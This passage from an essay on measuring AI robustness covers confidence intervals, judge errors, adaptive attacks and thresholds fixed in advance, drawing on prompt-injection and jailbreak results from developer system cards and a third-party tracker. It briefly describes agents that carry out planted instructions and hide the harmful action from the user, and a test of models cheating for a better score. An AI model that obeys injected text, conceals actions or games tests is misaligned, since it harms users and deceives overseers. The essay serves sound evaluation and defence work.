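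The tester thinks the judge detects at least 80% of real successes and counts at most 1% of failures as successes. If so, the success rate of these attacks is between about 2.0% and 3.8%.

| Source of error | Possible size | What the money could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | About 1.1 points either way | 10,000 more goals, which reduce the margin to 0.3 points |
| Judge | Up to about 1 point either way | Labels for all 1,000 attempts, with $10,000 left over |
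| Weak attack | Possibly tens of points upwards | Adaptive attacks on 200 goals |

Using the whole test budget on more goals would produce a very precise 3.0% and a confident pass. That pass would be false if an adaptive attack would succeed 40% of the time. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) lists an old example of such an error. The developers of a defence for handwritten-digit classifiers claimed a robust accuracy of 99.06%, but a stronger attack reduced it to 3.6%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the sampling margin around the original claim would have been about 0.2 percentage points.

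The tester should therefore start by running the adaptive attack on only 20 goals, which costs $2,000. If eight attacks succeed and people confirm them for another $80, the interval is 22% to 61%. The system fails the test, and the tester still has $17,920 to spend on testing a repaired version.

If none of the 20 succeeds, the upper bound is still about 14%, so the tester has to continue. Suppose that after $15,000 and 150 goals, the adaptive attack has succeeded four times, and people confirm all four successes for another $40. The interval is now 1.0% to 6.7%. If the tester believes that this attack is about as good as the threat model permits, chance is now the largest source of error, and testing more goals is the best use of additional money. But the remaining $4,960 pays for only 49 more adaptive attacks. Even if all of them failed, the upper bound would be 5.1%, which is too high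 for the system to pass. Unless the tester can get a larger budget, it makes more sense to keep the money and apply the policy chosen in advance for undecided results.

Kaur gives another argument for better attacks. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the goal is to distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, a failed campaign provides as much evidence that a system is acceptable as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harmful answer. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and testers would have to measure the actual rates on systems known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

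Checking the judge is the first priority when the threshold is very low and the attack is already strong. In the earlier example with a 1% threshold, labelling the judge's 145 supposed successes would cost $1,450 at these prices and remove the false positives that made a secure system fail.

A tester who instead wants to correct the measured rate has to split spending between new attempts at $2 each and labels for estimating the judge's false positive rate at $10 each. When two independent errors can each be positive or negative, the total error depends mostly on the larger one. Errors of 4 points and 1 point combine to √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 points. Eliminating the 1-point error reduces the total only to 4.0, while halving the 4-point error reduces it to 2.2.

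For the judge with a 1% false positive rate, the best division of $20,000 is about $7,000 for attempts and $13,000 for labels. This gives a margin of about 0.75 points if the tester already knows how many real successes the judge detects. An even split is nearly as good, at 0.78 points, but spending $19,000 on attempts and $1,000 on labels gives a margin of 2.2 points, almost three times as large.

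## How are small differences reported, and what should a report state?

### Two Gemini models, 0.2 points apart

In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes independent safety results for models from many developers. According to iAfrica, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

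The difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is clear without a confidence interval, but the order of the two Gemini models is much less certain. If each model had been tested on its own random set of goals, it would take about 45,000 goals per model to bring the margin of error for a 0.2-point gap at these rates down to the size of the gap.

iAfrica gives a number of scenarios (25) only for the tracker's test of whether models cheat to get a better score. For prompt injection, the tracker may use the same benchmark as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July, which also came from Gray Swan and also allowed 15 attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, and that its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. With 1,130 attacks, that is about 40 per scenario.

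Suppose a tester tries each attack once and two of the 1,130 succeed. If both succeed in the same scenario, a random 15 of its 40 attacks will include at least one of them 62% of the time. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, the success rate within 15 attempts is 2.2%. If the two successes are in different scenarios, the rate is 2.7%. The same number of successes can therefore give results about half a percentage point apart, which is more than twice the gap between Argon and Carbon. On this evidence, the two Gemini models had the lowest rates, but it isn't clear which is more robust.

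Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Developers in such a race will want to advertise first place even when their lead is narrow, so it would help to give joint ranks to models that the test can't distinguish.

Details also get lost when other people repeat the results. Fakti.bg gives the same 2.3% and 2.5% but does not mention the 15 attacks. A reader who took 2.3% as the rate for a single attempt would expect about 30% within 15 attempts if all goals were equally hard, so the omission makes the models look worse. Leaving out the number of attempts can also make a model look better. The Decoder reported that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% within 100, and a reader given only the 4.7% would not know this.

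### Ranking models by counting violations

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, had a leaderboard called *Adversarial Robustness* that ranked models by how many of 1,000 harmful or manipulative prompts led to a seriously harmful answer. The company retired it in January 2025.

All the models faced the same prompts, so they should be compared with a paired test. In such a test, a difference of five or fewer violations can't be significant at the usual 5% level, however many prompts there are. A model with 10 violations would rank above one with 14, but even if the second model failed on the same ten prompts as the first and four others, the p-value would be 0.125.

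Scale AI documented its attacks carefully. Ten full-time red teamers wrote the prompts, 91.5% of them without targeting a particular model, and the person who selected the final set hadn't seen any model's responses. Scale AI also disclosed that the team had trained mostly on three models, which could have helped or hurt those models in the ranking. It defined two levels of harm and ranked models only on the more serious one. This information helps a reader judge whether the test was fair, but not whether a difference of four violations is meaningful.

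### What developers publish about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreaks in more detail than prompt injections. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, it gives 95% confidence intervals and explains that half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, OpenAI counts the model as robust only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, and plots the result for different values of n.

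OpenAI reports robustness to prompt injections hidden in outside content as an average per query. This average rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The paragraph with these figures includes neither the number of queries nor an interval.

If 99.79% is a simple share of queries, there must have been at least 466 of them, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 99.79%. Even with only 466 independent queries for each model, the drop of 3.6 points would be twice its margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The new rate is less certain. One success in 476 queries would give an interval of 0.04% to 1.2%, while 100 in 47,600 would give 0.17% to 0.26%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the first result would be undecided and the second would pass, although both rates round to 0.21%.

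OpenAI also uses "significantly" in two senses. It calls Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than its predecessor without mentioning a statistical test. In a section on images, it calls a decline in one category "not statistically significant". A developer who tests only the declines for significance will report too many improvements, because some of those will also be due to chance. A decline that isn't significant may still be real, especially if the test was small.

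Anthropic is more specific about repeated attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a passage from its July system card that compares models on the Gray Swan benchmark within 15 attempts. These are some of the comparisons, with the margin of error that each difference would have if all 1,130 attacks were independent trials:

| Comparison | Rates within 15 attempts | Margin for the difference | Anthropic's description |
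|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 5.5% and 2.0% | 1.6 points | Improved |
| Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | 2.6% and 2.0% | 1.2 points | Improved |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% and 20.0% | 3.3 points | Comparable |

By this calculation, only the first difference is significant, so "comparable" would have been a better description of the second as well. The true margins are probably wider because attacks within a scenario are related. If only the 28 scenarios counted as independent, the margin for the first comparison could be as wide as ten points, but the 18-point gap between Sol and Opus 5 would still be significant.

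Developers often describe a result as a record. Anthropic described Mythos 5's score on Gray Swan's benchmark as the "lowest—that is, best—result yet seen". Opus 5 then scored lower, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. If three successive models were equally robust and their scores differed only by chance, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the second and third both set records. A record is good evidence of progress when the margin is large, but the phrase "most robust to date" leaves out the margin.

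Google's wording is the hardest to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's 217-page safety report, which claims that the model resisted prompt injections "in most test scenarios". That could mean 51% or 99%. He also quotes the shorter model card, which says that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a verdict that omits the thresholds and the margin by which the results met them. He complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and that Google switched between two older models as the baseline so that Argon always came out ahead. Gray Swan's attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks is much more informative, and more favourable to Google than "most" suggests.

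Google's earlier card for Gemini 3 was similarly vague. VentureBeat notes that it called the model "our most secure model yet" and gave improvements relative to earlier models without absolute attack success rates. Halving the rate could mean a drop from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. An earlier statement by Google DeepMind (2025) is also vague about numbers, but its verdict is sensible. It describes Gemini as more resistant after training, adds that "no model is completely immune", and says the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

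Developers' figures can look alike but come from different tests. Astra's 0.21% per query is close to Opus 5's 0.2% for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, but OpenAI tested Astra with attacks by its own GPT-Red and used the same approach to train it. VentureBeat made a similar objection to comparing two developers' earlier results, because one developer measured resistance to known attacks and the other measured the success of an attacker who adapted in real time. The tracker's main advantage is that one organisation tests models from many developers. Gray Swan also says that it pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings, although it works with several of the companies it ranks. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's tests, and its model still came last on prompt injection.

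### What researchers recommend

Beyer and colleagues observe that researchers rarely report uncertainty with jailbreak results. They want researchers to report intervals and software settings, use larger sets of prompts, and check the judge by hand for new attacks and defences.

Chouldechova and colleagues focus more on what the rate is supposed to measure. They want researchers to state which goals are in scope, what the attacker may do and what counts as success, and to report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. In the jailbreak study they criticised, one method had 392 times as many chances as the other. Confidence intervals wouldn't have corrected this unfair comparison and might have made it look more rigorous.

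These recommendations are compatible, but they lead to different priorities when money is short. Someone who follows Beyer and colleagues might spend it on more prompts, while someone who follows Chouldechova and colleagues would first check that both systems faced the same test. The second approach makes more sense for comparisons, since adding prompts can't fix a comparison of two different quantities. Once the comparison is fair, the interval shows whether sampling error could explain a gap of one or two percentage points.

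Zhang and colleagues advise counting the distinct responses that repeated attempts produce. Nguyen and colleagues calculate how false successes accumulate over repeated attempts, so a report should give the judge's error rate for the whole series as well as for a single attempt. Maple and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread of results across attack settings.

The research papers mostly give advice on measuring and comparing. The UKAS rule for laboratories is still the clearest advice on turning a measurement into a verdict. An AI report that ends with a verdict of "secure" needs both.

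The definition of success is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. In the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3.2%. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so an agent that obeyed the attacker but mentioned it in its reply counted as having resisted. This definition is reasonable if the user can still undo the damage, but not if, for example, the agent has already sent money. The rate could have been higher under CAISI's earlier definition, which required only that the agent complete the malicious task.

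Reports should also say how hard the attackers tried. Gray Swan's competition had 464 participants, lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's original GPT-5 system card described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers. Such figures don't prove that the attacks were good, but they let a reader distinguish these tests from a few hours of trying old jailbreaks.

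### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces, "The system is secure, with a 1% attack success rate." A full version, with invented numbers, might read as follows.

> Our staff tried to make the agent send private files to a stranger by planting text in emails and web pages that it reads. They knew how its defences worked but had no access to the model's internals. They spent 240 hours adapting their attacks to this agent, then made up to ten attempts in each of 400 scenarios. With the defences switched off, the same attacks succeeded in 70% of scenarios. With them on, the agent sent the files in 4 of the 400 scenarios, or 1.0% within ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 2.5%, which accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not for better attacks. People confirmed all four successes. The judge, a language model, detected 45 of 50 known successes, so it may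 miss up to about a fifth of real ones. If it does, the upper limit rises to about 3.2%. Before the test, we set a threshold of 2% within ten attempts. The verdict is undecided, and the agent will not have access to private files until it passes a further test.

The measured rate is still 1%, but the verdict is no longer "secure". The test with the defences off shows that the attacks could break an unprotected agent, but attacks designed for the defences might still have been too weak.

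The full version also shows that the developer needs to test more scenarios and check the judge on more than 50 known successful attacks. If the agent had failed in 10 of 1,000 scenarios, the interval's upper limit would have been 1.8%, below the threshold. But if the judge misses a fifth of successful attacks, that limit would rise to about 2.3%, so the verdict could still be undecided.

With a threshold of 5%, the same results would support a pass, because even 3.2% is below it. The verdict should then be "passed against attackers with this access and this much effort" rather than "secure".

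Few readers will repeat three paragraphs, so the developer should also supply a short version with the most important details, such as "Undecided: attacks succeeded in 4 of 400 scenarios within ten attempts, against a limit of 2%." This version omits the judge's error rate but keeps the number of attempts, the threshold and the verdict.

A report should also explain why a verdict is undecided. In the September system card, Anthropic reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Running more cases of the same test wouldn't fix either problem. In the invented example, the result is undecided largely because of chance, so more scenarios would help.

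### Why the threshold comes first

A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the result can make almost any system pass. In the example, the interval ended at 2.5%, so the developer could have picked 3%, ignored the judge's misses and announced a pass. A 3% threshold is not wrong in itself, but a reader could not tell whether the developer would have picked 5% if the interval had ended at 4.5%.

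A developer can also make an agent appear to meet a 5% threshold by choosing which setting to report as the main result after seeing the results for all of them. Suppose the agent's true attack success rate is 6% in each of four settings, such as coding, browsing, email and computer use, and the tester tries 100 goals in each. The chance of measuring less than 5% in a given setting is 28%, but the chance of doing so in at least one of the four is 73%.

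Before testing, the tester should write down the threshold, the number of attempts, what counts as a case, the judge, the type of interval, the stopping rule and what happens if the verdict is undecided. A dated copy held by someone outside the company would let others check that nothing changed. Google's phrase "required launch thresholds" suggests that the company set limits in advance, but outsiders can't confirm that without seeing them.

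Testers should fix the minimum effort before the test starts, but not the attack itself. If a tester thinks of a better attack halfway through, they should use it, because a genuine success is evidence of a weakness no matter when someone thought of the attack. Without a fixed minimum effort, a developer could stop as soon as the rate looked low and describe the test as complete.

If an operator learns that its system faces ten times as many attacks as expected, the old threshold is ten times too high. The operator should then publish the new threshold with the reason for the change, and give the verdict under both. A threshold may also need to change when a test is replaced, because 5% on an easy test doesn't mean the same as 5% on a harder one. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models saturated them, and Anthropic replaced its older Gray Swan benchmark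 for the same reason. Running the old and new tests on a few of the same models would help to show what the new threshold should be.

### Objections to full reporting

A report should state next to a confidence interval that it covers only the attacks tested. Otherwise, as some people object, the interval can make the result look more certain than it is. An interval of 0.4% to 2.5% appears to give the full range of possibilities, but a better attack could succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against one defence from 2% to 96%. Leaving out the interval doesn't help, because a bare 1% looks even more certain. If the attacks weren't adapted to the defence at all, the report should give the lower limit and say that the test provides no useful upper limit for a capable attacker.

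Some requirements are harder for a small research group to meet than others. The group can calculate an interval from just two counts, describe the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge in an hour or so, and read 100 answers by hand in a day or two. It may not have the resources for thousands of goals or weeks of adaptive attacks, but it needs those only if it wants to claim that a system is secure. A group with 40 goals and no successes can report that the true rate for its attack is probably below 7.2%. It can also publish the outcome of every attempt, so that others can calculate the rate for fewer attempts or combine the results with their own.

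Whether a detailed report helps attackers depends on which details it includes. The number of cases, the interval and the judge's error rate are of little use to an attacker. The text of a successful attack is useful, and success rates for each kind of attack could show an attacker where to start. A developer can leave the text out of the report, give it to the people who can fix the weakness, and publish the detailed rates once they have fixed it. Keeping the text private also prevents other developers from training on it, since that training would make the test less useful.

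Keeping the details of a defence secret has limited value, as Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON showed. A developer might still reasonably keep some of them private, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts or the threshold.
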